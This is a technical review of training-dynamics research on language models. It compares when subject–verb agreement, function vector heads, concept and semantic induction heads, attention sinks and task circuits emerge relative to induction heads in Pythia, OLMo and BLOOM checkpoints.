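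BLiMP accuracy in the small models starts to rise at 4 million tokens, long before the syntactic attention or induction score does, so some grammatical choices evidently need neither kind of head. Bigram statistics, which a model learns very early, are enough to favor "keys are" over "keys is". The second rise, from about 64 million tokens, is more likely to reflect grammar that requires attention, but it follows syntactic attention and induction so closely that we can't tell from the timing which of them, if either, made it possible.

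### Choosing the right verb

Subject–verb agreement is the best studied of these choices. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut tracked it through the training of three models with about a billion parameters each. They used 3,577 items from BLiMP in which a single token decides the answer. Some are easy, such as "The octopi", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". Others include a distracting noun, as in "The granddaughters of every customer", where "don't" is correct but the nearer noun agrees with "doesn't".

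Pythia 1B scored near chance at 128 million tokens (step 64) and above 90 percent at 4 billion (step 2,000), so the improvement spans the whole period in which induction heads form. Bayazit and colleagues take a smaller bend in the curve at 1 billion tokens (step 512) as a sign that the model learned some subtasks, such as agreement with irregular plurals, before harder ones with distracting clauses. After 4 billion tokens, accuracy stayed about the same until the end of training.

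This order makes sense because in "The octopi have", the verb comes straight after the noun, so the model only needs to know which verb forms follow that noun. In the sentence about granddaughters, that strategy gives the wrong answer because another noun comes between the subject and the verb, so the model has to keep track of the subject's number.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, dated the improvement in agreement in Pythia-410M. They averaged accuracy over BLiMP's six sets of agreement items and found the interval in which it rose fastest on a logarithmic time scale. That interval lies between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the date they give, step 1,414, is its logarithmic midpoint. By this measure, agreement improved fastest late in the phase change, when induction heads were already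 strong. Pythia's learning-rate warm-up ended in the same interval, at step 1,430, which makes the coincidence harder to interpret. The fastest improvement can also come well after accuracy starts to rise.

The other two models are less informative. In OLMo 1B, accuracy had already improved by the first public checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, so we can't date the early improvement. Accuracy improved again at 4 billion and levelled off at around 33 billion. For BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues used a similar test in six languages. Accuracy jumped between the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, an elevenfold increase in training. The jump was larger in some languages than in others, and accuracy levelled off after 55 billion. Because the timing is so coarse and the study didn't measure induction in either model, we can't tell whether agreement or induction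 came first.

Agreement develops more slowly in OLMo and BLOOM, which suggests that it isn't a single event. But the models differ in their data, batch size and languages, and a plateau that takes more tokens to reach may not come later relative to induction head formation.

### Features that matter for agreement

Bayazit and colleagues also asked which features the models use for agreement, and when. For each feature in their crosscoders, which cover the middle layer, they estimated how much worse the model's choice would become without it. The choice is measured by

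$$m(x) = \ln p(t_{\text{wrong}} \mid x) - \ln p(t_{\text{correct}} \mid x),$$

and the indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the rise in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. To compare checkpoints, they calculate the share of a feature's total effect that belongs to each one:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

A feature with a share of 1 at a checkpoint matters for agreement only at that checkpoint. The researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which is much faster than removing thousands of features one at a time. When they removed the ten most important features individually in Pythia 1B, the relative damage at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with these shares and 0.787 with decoder norms. The decoder norm, which reflects a feature's strength in the activations, is therefore a poorer guide than the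 share to when the model uses the feature for agreement.

In Pythia 1B, the features that matter change roughly as follows:

- At 128 million tokens, they include detectors for word endings such as "-ese". Features for the words "people" and "men" matter about equally at 128 million and 1 billion tokens.
- At 1 billion, features for nouns ending in "-ists" and "-ans" have become important, along with one for regular plural nouns that refer to groups of people.
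- By 4 billion, the feature for regular plurals referring to people no longer contributes. Other features cover plural nouns more broadly, and one responds to regular and irregular plurals that refer to groups of people.
- At the end of training, features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", have gained importance, even though accuracy has barely changed since 4 billion tokens.

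Bayazit and colleagues interpret this as a shift from detecting particular words to detecting grammatical categories. The overall direction seems right, with exceptions. A fairly general feature for plural nouns already matters at 1 billion tokens. The feature for the singular noun "man" has 52 percent of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 1 percent at 4 billion and 46 percent at the end. Either the model stopped using this feature and later started again, or the crosscoder assigned the same information to another feature in between.

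The two English models also differ in which features come late. In Pythia 1B, a feature for nouns formed from verbs contributes to agreement mainly at the end of training. In OLMo 1B, a similar feature contributes only at 4 billion tokens, the earliest of the three checkpoints in that comparison. The timing of such features is therefore a poor basis for a general timetable.

Some of the early features may be prominent because of the test's vocabulary. Bayazit and colleagues suspect this of a BLOOM feature that represents "boss" in several languages, since the word is common in the test sentences. The vocabulary is the same at every checkpoint, so it can't explain the change over time, but a test with different nouns might well produce a different list of features. Annotating the features also took some judgement, although the annotators didn't see the features' shares while they worked.

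In BLOOM, features used for agreement in several languages become more common late in training. At 6 billion tokens, the model has a separate feature for the main verb in English. By 341 billion, the most important features overlap much more between languages, especially between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. They overlap less for Hindi and Arabic, whose agreement systems are more complex. Accuracy had levelled off long before, so this change reorganised an existing ability.

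In an agreement example from Ge and colleagues, features for plural nouns form before features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb. A plural-noun feature is enough for "The octopi have", but "The keys to the cabinet are" also requires the model to recognise where the intervening phrase ends. This order matches the bend in Pythia's accuracy curve and fits Ge and colleagues' finding that more complex patterns generally emerge later. However, the order of these two grammatical features doesn't by itself show when either forms relative to the induction heads.

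### When the verb's number becomes readable

Unlike a crosscoder, a probe can test for one chosen grammatical property. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-410M's activations at the last token before a verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. Each sentence had one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb.

They subtracted the accuracy of a control probe, trained on labels assigned at random to each final token, so that a probe couldn't score well just by memorising words. The difference rose fastest at about step 297, averaged over layers. By this measure, the model represents whether the coming verb is singular or plural well over 1,000 steps before BLiMP accuracy rises fastest.

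The gap may be smaller than it looks. The intervening nouns always have the opposite number to the subject, so a probe could guess that the verb was singular just by recognising a plural noun right before it. This probably explains why the final token alone gives 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 66.9 percent for always choosing the more common answer. The control doesn't remove this shortcut, because its labels are unrelated to whether a noun is plural. The probe's accuracy reached 93 percent, clearly above what the final token allows, only after roughly 1,000 steps. So the early rise could largely reflect the number of the nearest noun. Firm evidence that the model carries the subject's number across the intervening nouns comes later, at about the time induction heads become strong.

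Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also measured when the next-token loss was most sensitive to grammatical directions in the activations. For the directions $U$ that a probe uses, and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the activations, they calculate

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^{\top} g\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

Concept Energy measures how much more of the squared gradient lies along the probe's directions than along those of a control probe, on a base-2 logarithmic scale. A value of 1 means that the loss is about twice as sensitive to the probe's directions as to the control's.

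The first clear peak for verb number came at about step 357, too close to step 297 to say which event came first. In Pythia 1B, the values for parts of speech, dependency types and the distance between dependent words mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, then declined but stayed positive. The loss was therefore especially sensitive to basic grammatical categories before or during the formation of induction heads. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the model relies on those categories.

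### What falls before, during and after

Among these model families, only Pythia has early enough checkpoints and known dates for both grammar and induction. The table uses the same limits as earlier. A feature counts as "before" if it is present by step 256, "during" if it appears between steps 512 and 1,000, and "after" if it is still absent at step 3,000.

| What forms | Model | Evidence from | Place relative to the landmark |
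|---|---|---|---|
| Features for "people" and "men" that affect agreement | Pythia 1B | Step 64 | Before |
| Syntactic attention structure | Pythia 70M to 410M | Step 256 | Before, by one checkpoint |
| Readable number of the coming verb | Pythia-410M | About step 297 (fastest rise) | Unresolved |
| Main rise in BLiMP accuracy | Pythia 70M to 410M | Just after step 256 (start) | Before or during |
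| Agreement accuracy | Pythia-410M | Steps 1,000 to 2,000 (fastest rise) | Improves mostly during; start unresolved |
| Preposition feature that affects agreement | Pythia 1B | Negligible at step 2,000, important at the end | Probably after |

The timing of the features for "people" and "men" relative to induction is the most certain, because the evidence comes from the same model in which Xu measured induction. Bayazit and colleagues set effects below 0.1 to zero, so these features must already have had some influence at step 64. That influence may reflect little more than bigram knowledge, and the model as a whole still chose verbs at close to chance.

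Syntactic attention counts as forming before the induction heads only if the attachment score at step 256 reflects more than previous-token heads. If it doesn't, it is unclear when heads that follow longer grammatical relations formed, and they could have formed alongside the induction heads or later.

Agreement can't develop mainly after induction heads form, because Pythia 1B is above 90 percent accuracy by step 2,000. Agreement with a neighbouring noun probably begins before the landmark, while agreement across a distracting noun improves mostly during it. The evidence for this division is a bend in an average accuracy curve and the kinds of features that matter at each stage. Plotting accuracy separately for each kind of sentence, alongside the same model's prefix-matching score, would test this directly.

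The improvement in agreement during the phase change is unlikely to come from copying, since BLiMP's short sentences rarely contain anything for an induction head to copy.

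## Meaning, tasks and attention sinks after the landmark

An induction head continues "New" with "York" when that pair occurred earlier in the text. This kind of copying isn't enough to translate a word, supply its opposite or work out a rule from examples, because the right answer usually isn't there to copy. Other attention heads contribute to these abilities. Most of the evidence suggests that they take on this role after the model learns literal copying, and some of them were induction heads first.

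Some knowledge of meaning appears earlier. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues could identify broad word categories, such as animal nouns, from the output matrix by step 1,000 of training. This is knowledge about single words, whereas the heads described here carry meaning from one place in a text to another.

### Heads that carry a task

Suppose a prompt contains ten pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and ends with "early:". At the final colon, an induction head would attend to the words that followed earlier colons and make "cold" or "short" a more likely prediction. To answer "late", the model must infer that the task is to give opposites.

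Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry information about the task. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, computed as the sum of a few heads' average outputs. Adding it to a model's activations often makes the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

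Finding these heads takes three steps. The researchers first average a head's output over many prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task. Finally, they run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace the output of head $h$ with its average $\bar a_h$, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

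$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := \bar a_h) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

They averaged this score over 37 tasks, including naming a country's capital, translating from English to French and picking the first item in a list. The 2 percent of heads with the highest averages count as function vector heads, and the 2 percent with the highest prefix-matching scores count as induction heads.

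The score also depends on what the rest of the model has learned. A signal to name capitals can't raise the probability of "Paris" unless the model has learned that Paris is the capital of France. So a low score at an early checkpoint could mean that no head carries the task signal yet, or that the model hasn't learned the answers.

Yin and Steinhardt computed induction and function vector scores at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) and function vector heads at around step 16,000 (34 billion). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. Pythia's learning-rate warm-up ended at step 1,430, so it can't have caused the later rise in function vector scores.

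The size of the gap is uncertain because there are only eight checkpoints and the paper gives no rule for dating either rise. The main text describes the gap as substantial, but a figure caption describes function vector scores as rising only "slightly later". The smallest model adds little evidence because its function vector scores are very low even at the end of training, but the order of the two rises seems secure in the larger models.

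Few-shot accuracy, meaning how often the model correctly completes prompts that include a few examples of the task, began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared, well before function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the initial improvement and function vector heads to the later gains.

### Induction heads that change roles

Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt don't say how many heads did this. They mostly write "many", but use "some" in their table of findings.

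By the end of training, induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven of the 12 models studied (which also included GPT-2 and Llama 2), no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But in most models the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

None of the final induction heads had a high function vector score at any checkpoint. Yin and Steinhardt take this one-way pattern as support for their preferred explanation, in which induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. But the pattern was likely anyway, because hardly any head had a high function vector score before step 16,000, which left little opportunity for a function vector head to turn into an induction head.

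They also consider whether these heads still perform both functions at the end of training, and their induction scores fell only because they now divide their attention between the two. They doubt it, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm. That result shows that some function vector heads work without induction, but the heads that changed could still be doing both. Other function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so a head can evidently take on this role without first being an induction head.

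### What few-shot learning depends on

Yin and Steinhardt also removed 1 to 20 percent of the heads in the 12 finished models by replacing each head's output with its average. On 19 tasks, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

Removing induction heads still did some harm, mostly because some of them also had high function vector scores. When the researchers kept the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters was about as harmful as removing random heads. Keeping the top induction heads while removing function vector heads made much less difference, and performance still dropped a lot.

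For the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the difference narrowed in larger models. The two measures of "in-context learning", this loss-based score and few-shot accuracy, therefore depend on partly different heads. This explains how the loss-based score can stay flat after the phase change while few-shot accuracy keeps improving for the rest of training.

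These experiments used only finished models, so they don't show which heads few-shot accuracy depended on earlier in training. Repeating them on checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would test whether accuracy depended mainly on induction heads before it came to depend on function vector heads.

### Copying words whole

Many words take up several tokens. "Windowpane", for example, may be split into "window", "p" and "ane". An ordinary induction head copies such a word one token at a time. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies other heads, called concept induction heads, that seem to copy the word as a unit.

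Their test uses a string of random tokens followed by a name with several tokens, $c_1 c_2 \ldots$, and then repeats the random string. At the end of the repeat, the model should start the name again. The researchers take a head's output at this point and insert it into a second prompt, where the first half has different tokens and there is nothing to copy. The head's concept copying score is the resulting change in the probability of the name's second token, averaged over 1,024 names:

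$$P(c_2 \mid \text{head's output inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{second prompt unchanged}).$$

A head that copies only the next token would affect $c_1$, so an effect on $c_2$ suggests that the head carries more of the name. The test for ordinary token-copying heads used random tokens in place of names and measured the probability of the next token.

Single heads have tiny effects. The strongest concept head in Llama 2 raises the probability of the second token by 0.0011, and the next strongest has less than a tenth of that effect. But the attention patterns are consistent with the scores. Token-copying heads attend to the next token, "window", while concept-copying heads tend to attend to the end of the word, "ane", where models usually store information about the whole word.

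Removing groups of heads gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave each model a list of ten words and the start of a second list that copied the first, translated it, or gave synonyms or antonyms. Without its main concept heads, Llama 2 got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without its main token-copying heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token-copying heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, but in Pythia-6.9B the effects of removing token-copying heads were less clear.

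Concept heads also do a different job from function vector heads. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of Llama 2's top 80 concept heads on a Spanish-to-Italian prompt and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. In a similar experiment, inserting the outputs of function vector heads changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. Heads' concept scores and function vector scores are weakly correlated, and in each of the two Llama models, one head ranks first on both.

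The evidence on timing is much more limited. Feucht and colleagues followed the top four heads of each kind through the training of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads copied single tokens before they copied concepts, which suggests they developed from token induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The paper plots the training curves without giving dates, so it supports this order for a few heads in one model but doesn't establish the delay between the landmark and the start of concept copying.

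### Promoting a related word

A head can also attend to one word and raise the probability of another. For example, it might attend to "pen" and make "writing" more likely. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls these semantic induction heads, although the term also covers heads for grammatical relations, such as between a verb and its object.

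They score a head at positions where it attends most to one word of a related pair and where both words have already appeared. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the head's output alone gives to an earlier token $k$, and let $q_k$ be the amount by which $p_k$ exceeds the average over all earlier tokens, or zero if it doesn't. The relation index for the related word $o$ is

$$\frac{q_o}{\sum_k q_k}.$$

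An index of 1 means that the related word is the only earlier token the head promotes above the average.

In a fully trained model with 1.8 billion parameters, the index reached almost 0.3 for subjects and objects. It stayed below 0.1 with the tenth token of the text in place of the related word. That baseline is weak, because related words tend to be close together and the tenth token may be far away, so a head that simply favoured nearby words could score above it.

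The test of relations between entities, such as "part of" and "used for", has a more serious problem. The researchers replaced every entity with a capital letter so that each would be a single token. The letter doesn't identify the entity it replaced, so a high index must come from the surrounding words or from something simpler, such as position. The result is poor evidence that these heads store knowledge about the entities.

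Ren and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters and saved it every 200 steps, or roughly every 0.8 billion tokens. The copying scores of some heads began to rise at step 200. The relation index for grammatical relations rose from the start in some heads but only after step 1,000 or 2,000 (4 to 8 billion tokens) in others. The paper also plots relations between entities but gives no timings for them.

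They compared these dates with few-shot tests in which the model had to label pairs of words. A fruit followed by a month might get the label 0, and a month followed by a fruit the label 1. From about step 400, the model answered with a digit more often when it had more examples, which it could do by copying what followed earlier colons. It began to choose the right digit with reasonable accuracy around step 1,400, given 20 examples. The copying scores of some heads had started to fall around step 1,000, perhaps because copying a label often gives the wrong answer.

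Ren and colleagues infer that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning, but their only evidence is that some of these heads form at about the right time. They didn't remove any heads, and they chose to plot heads whose index rose. They also didn't measure prefix matching. A copying score measures whether a head promotes the token it attends to, whichever token that is, so it can't show when induction heads form. The order in this model is consistent with literal copying coming first, but the study doesn't establish it.

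### A theory of late dependencies

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, argue that gradient descent itself delays the learning of deeper relations. Frequent local patterns produce large gradients early in training, so heads learn to attend to tokens such as punctuation. Once a head does this, it learns little about anything else. If $s$ is its attention score for a more informative token and $A$ is the share of attention that this token gets, then

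$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = A\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right).$$

When $A$ is close to zero, so is the gradient, and the head has almost no pressure to attend to that token.

The equation is correct for a single head, but a transformer has many heads, and the equation doesn't imply that all of them will settle on local patterns. Induction heads also connect distant tokens, and they form early. The theory does have some support. A small transformer trained on artificial code learned to track variables sooner when the researchers blocked the gradients from punctuation and similar tokens.

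"Semantics" in this paper mostly means knowing which earlier assignment a variable in a program refers to, which has little to do with the meaning of words. In Pythia-160M, Zhao and Du measured how closely the gradients aligned with the direction that would link a variable to its source. The alignment started near zero, spiked at step 5,000, and rose steadily from step 20,000 (42 billion tokens). It measures the direction in which training pushed the weights, so it doesn't show whether the model could resolve variables.

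Zhao and Du's results for Pythia-1.4B also weaken the case for a general delay. For chains of statements such as "The Alpha is the Bravo", heads already linked each name to the preceding one at step 1,000, the earliest of three checkpoints. Only the equivalent pattern in code appeared later, which they attribute partly to the smaller amount of code in the training data. They don't date the formation of induction heads, so their study at most suggests that tracking variables in code develops after the landmark.

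### Attention sinks

Many heads in a trained model place most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the first token may serve as a place to put attention when the head has nothing to contribute.

Xu tracked the appearance of attention sinks and induction heads during the pretraining of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. A head counts as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times the baseline and this is the strongest of the six attention patterns considered. The table gives the last listed checkpoint before each milestone and the first one after it, in billions of tokens.

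| Model | Three induction heads | Sinks are 10% of heads | Sinks are 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1–6.3 | 1.1–6.3 | 80–300 |
| OLMo 1B | 10–23 | 117–264 | 117–264 |
| OLMoE | by 20 | 20–41 | 104–419 |

Xu compares the first checkpoint after each milestone. In OLMo, induction is in place by 23 billion tokens and half of all heads are attention sinks by 264 billion, a ratio of about 11. In OLMoE, the milestones come at 20 and 419 billion, a ratio of 21. The checkpoints are too far apart to give precise ratios. The ratio in OLMo could be anywhere from 5 to 26. In OLMoE it is at least 5, with no upper limit because induction had already formed by the first public checkpoint.

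The milestones also mark different stages, since three induction heads are the beginning of a small circuit, while half of all heads becoming sinks is a late stage in the spread of sinks. In Pythia, no head was a sink at step 512, and 14 of the 128 heads were sinks by step 3,000, so sinks began to form during the phase change or soon after it. In OLMoE, 3.5 percent of heads were already sinks at the first checkpoint. Only OLMo shows a clear gap between the first induction heads and the first sinks, but the paper is inconsistent about when those sinks appeared. Its tables show none at 52 billion tokens, while its text describes one appearing at 10 billion.

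We can be fairly confident that most attention sinks form long after the landmark in all three models. It is unclear whether the first sinks in Pythia and OLMoE also form that late.

The share of sinks jumped from 7 to 70 percent between adjacent checkpoints in OLMo but rose more gradually in the other two models. Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, because OLMoE sends each token through only some of its parameters and the paper describes both models as trained on the same web corpus, DCLM. This explanation depends on both models having been trained on that corpus. Xu's paper is a single-author preprint, and it uses only one training run per model, so the difference could also be due to chance.

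In all three models, the first two layers had no sinks at any checkpoint. Sinks mostly appeared first in the middle layers and spread outward, and heads that became sinks stayed sinks.

### The heads change while copying continues

Induction heads are much less permanent. About a third of the heads in Xu's early and final induction circuits belonged to both (33 percent in Pythia and OLMo, 29 percent in OLMoE). These circuits contain only a few heads, so one head near the selectivity threshold can noticeably change the overlap. It ranged from 20 to 50 percent with thresholds between 30 and 100.

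Overlap can be low for different reasons. In OLMo, no induction head dropped out, and the overlap is low only because others joined later. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at the first checkpoint fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training, while another head rose from 25 to 165. These changes are far too large to be noise around the threshold. OLMoE's first checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens, so its earliest induction heads may already have been replaced by then.

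To find out whether the heads that dropped out still mattered, Xu removed them and measured accuracy on the artificial A B … A test:

| Heads removed | Change when the circuit formed | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three heads that became sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE: all heads that dropped out | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
| OLMoE: one head that became a duplicate-token head | not tested alone | −3.1 points |

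A duplicate-token head attends from a token to its own previous occurrence. This does not contribute to the textbook induction circuit, but it would help in the version that finds the position of the earlier A and moves one place to the right. Another head in OLMoE, which detected duplicates throughout training and was never an induction head, was also necessary. Removing it caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Counting only the heads that attend to the B therefore misses part of the mechanism.

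The ability to copy persists, but Xu's experiment suggests that it weakens during training, contrary to Xu's conclusion that it is stable and only the heads behind it change. Removing heads earlier in training lowered accuracy by 10 points, so accuracy must have been at least 10 percent before the removal. The finished models scored only 4 to 5 percent, a fall of half or more. This decline may not extend to ordinary text, since a well-trained model might reasonably assign a low probability to one pair repeating in a long string of gibberish.

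Both this study and Yin and Steinhardt's found former induction heads in Pythia 1B. Xu classified heads by their attention on random tokens, which contain no task to carry out. A function vector head might place its attention on the first token of such text, so some of Xu's former induction heads could be function vector heads. If so, removing them would do no harm on the copying test but might reduce few-shot accuracy. Neither paper appears to have checked whether the two groups of heads overlap, which would require only the function vector scores of Pythia's three former induction heads.

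The landmark thus dates the start of induction but doesn't identify a fixed set of heads. Picking the best induction heads in a finished model and tracing them back through training can therefore misdate it. In Pythia 1B, L4·H4 is strong both early and late, but L7·H0, which has a selectivity of 113 at the end of training, wasn't yet an induction head when the circuit formed, so tracing L7·H0 alone would date induction too late. Taking the highest score of any head at each checkpoint avoids this error. Experiments that remove heads can have a similar problem, because removing the final induction heads from an early checkpoint would leave in place some of the heads that were copying at that time.

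## Whether the order holds across model sizes

Most evidence about timing comes from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and much of it comes from a single size. Applying it to other sizes assumes that induction heads form at the same point in small and large models, and that other features form the same amount of training before or after them. If induction heads always formed after 1 billion tokens, but a grammatical feature formed after 2 billion tokens in a small model and 800 million in a large one, the first assumption would hold but the order would reverse.

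### A formula for the landmark

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the landmark before training begins. They used 35 models, namely 29 GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters and six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. If $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads begin to form after this many updates:

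$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Each update uses $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of tokens at that point is

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. Doubling the context length has a similar effect, with 35 percent fewer updates and 30 percent more tokens.

The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1, or about 0.82 billion tokens, which is roughly step 390. For a small model with batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives 574,000 × 5.7 × 13.9, or about 46 million tokens, which is roughly step 2,800.

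These dates mark when induction heads start to form, so they are earlier than dates based on when the heads pass a threshold or are plainly visible. The figure of about 2 billion tokens for Pythia, given by both Tigges et al. and Yin and Steinhardt, is one of these later dates.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's precision. The token count is the number of updates multiplied by the number of tokens per update, $B \times C$, which is known in advance and ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models. Much of the correlation comes from this known quantity. A harder test fits the formula to 28 of the models and predicts the number of updates for the other seven. In five such tests, the formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variance.

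The formula can also be far off for a particular setup. With a batch size of 16, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the average onset over three seeds from about 3,200 updates to 2,900, a drop of 11 percent where the formula predicts 35. With a context of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the average onset by 16 percent instead of the predicted 40.

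The benefit of larger batches and longer contexts seems to shrink as they grow. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that, beyond a certain batch size, extra examples hardly improve the direction of each update. They also saw signs that very long contexts can delay induction heads, perhaps because a head has more positions to search. If long contexts do cause a delay, the formula applies only below some context length.

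### How firmly the data rule out an effect of size

When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the formula, the exponent on size was −0.003, with a p-value of 0.97. Size was also not significant when they dated the onset by logit attribution, accuracy or mean rank instead of prefix matching.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125. The largest model has 138 times as many parameters as the smallest, so an exponent at either end of the interval would shift the onset by a factor of nearly two over that range. The data therefore rule out a large effect of size but not a moderate one.

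All the models above 350 million parameters are from Pythia and were trained with the same batch size and context length. Pythia's early checkpoints are also widely spaced, which makes a modest difference between these models hard to detect. More closely spaced checkpoints exist only for the smaller models.

Olsson and colleagues provide separate evidence from models with up to 13 billion parameters. The phase change they observed occurred in a similar window at every size, though somewhat earlier in the small models. Together, the studies make it likely that the landmark moves by less than about a factor of two between 50 million and 13 billion parameters, if batch size and context length stay the same.

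### Circuits from small to large Pythia models

The second assumption, about the distance between the landmark and other features, is harder to test. Tigges and colleagues made the broadest attempt, using circuits, which are small sets of attention heads, MLPs and connections that account for how a model performs a task.

To find a circuit, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much the result would change if a connection carried the activations from a contrasting prompt. They ranked the connections by this estimate and looked for the smallest set that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They repeated this throughout training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, they measured task performance but did not look for circuits.

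One of the four tasks was subject–verb agreement. These were the other three:

- In indirect object identification, the model has to continue "After Ann and Tom got to the park, Tom threw the ball to" with "Ann".
- In the pronoun task, it has to choose "he" or "she" to match a name.
- In the greater-than task, it has to complete the end year of a war that began in, say, 1732 with a later year.

Three kinds of head matter for these tasks besides induction heads. Successor heads promote the next item in a series, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday". Name-mover heads attend to the correct name and copy it. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word the model is already likely to repeat. In Pythia, this helps rule out "Tom".

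Successor heads emerged at about the same time as induction heads, soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. Copy-suppression heads formed over the same period, but at varying speeds. Performance on the tasks rose as these heads appeared or just after.

Larger models didn't always learn faster. For the pronoun and greater-than tasks, all but the smallest models learned at roughly the same rate. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion were about as slow as the one with 160 million. The 70-million-parameter model never learned this task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit on how quickly the necessary heads can form, which would explain why extra size stops helping but not why the two largest models were slower.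 Developers usually train larger models at a lower learning rate, which could be part of the reason.

The dates for the heads have a weakness because the researchers added up the scores of only the heads in each checkpoint's circuit, and they acknowledge that circuits found before a model can do the task are mostly meaningless. A name-mover head that formed early, outside any working circuit, wouldn't count, which could make heads and task performance appear to emerge closer together than they really do. Scoring every head at every checkpoint would avoid the problem.

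Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed indirect object identification in much the same way. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, a second group of heads uses this to steer the name-mover heads away from that name, and the name-mover heads copy the other name. Only the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads.

Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Dating a feature by a single head is therefore riskier in a large model, because that head contributes less to the circuit's behavior.

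Later studies support the main finding that many heads form at similar times across model sizes, and that the heads performing a given function can change. They also extend the timeline in both directions, showing that induction heads begin to form well before 2 billion tokens and function vector heads don't emerge until about 34 billion.

### Ten runs at each size

The original Pythia suite has one run per size, so a difference between two sizes could be due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. The new runs differ in their initial weights and in how the training documents are shuffled. Because the documents are shuffled before they are joined into sequences, the sequences also differ between runs.

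The runs were very consistent. At every size and with nearly every seed, the models began to give better than random answers to multiple-choice questions at around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how often models of the same size but with different seeds gave the same answers, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two models agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. The models were most alike just as they began to answer questions properly. One likely reason is that they still relied on the same simple word statistics.

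Grammatical gender came earlier, with accuracy on BLiMP's gender-agreement sentences starting to rise between steps 100 and 1,000. A sudden preference for male words appeared in the same period.

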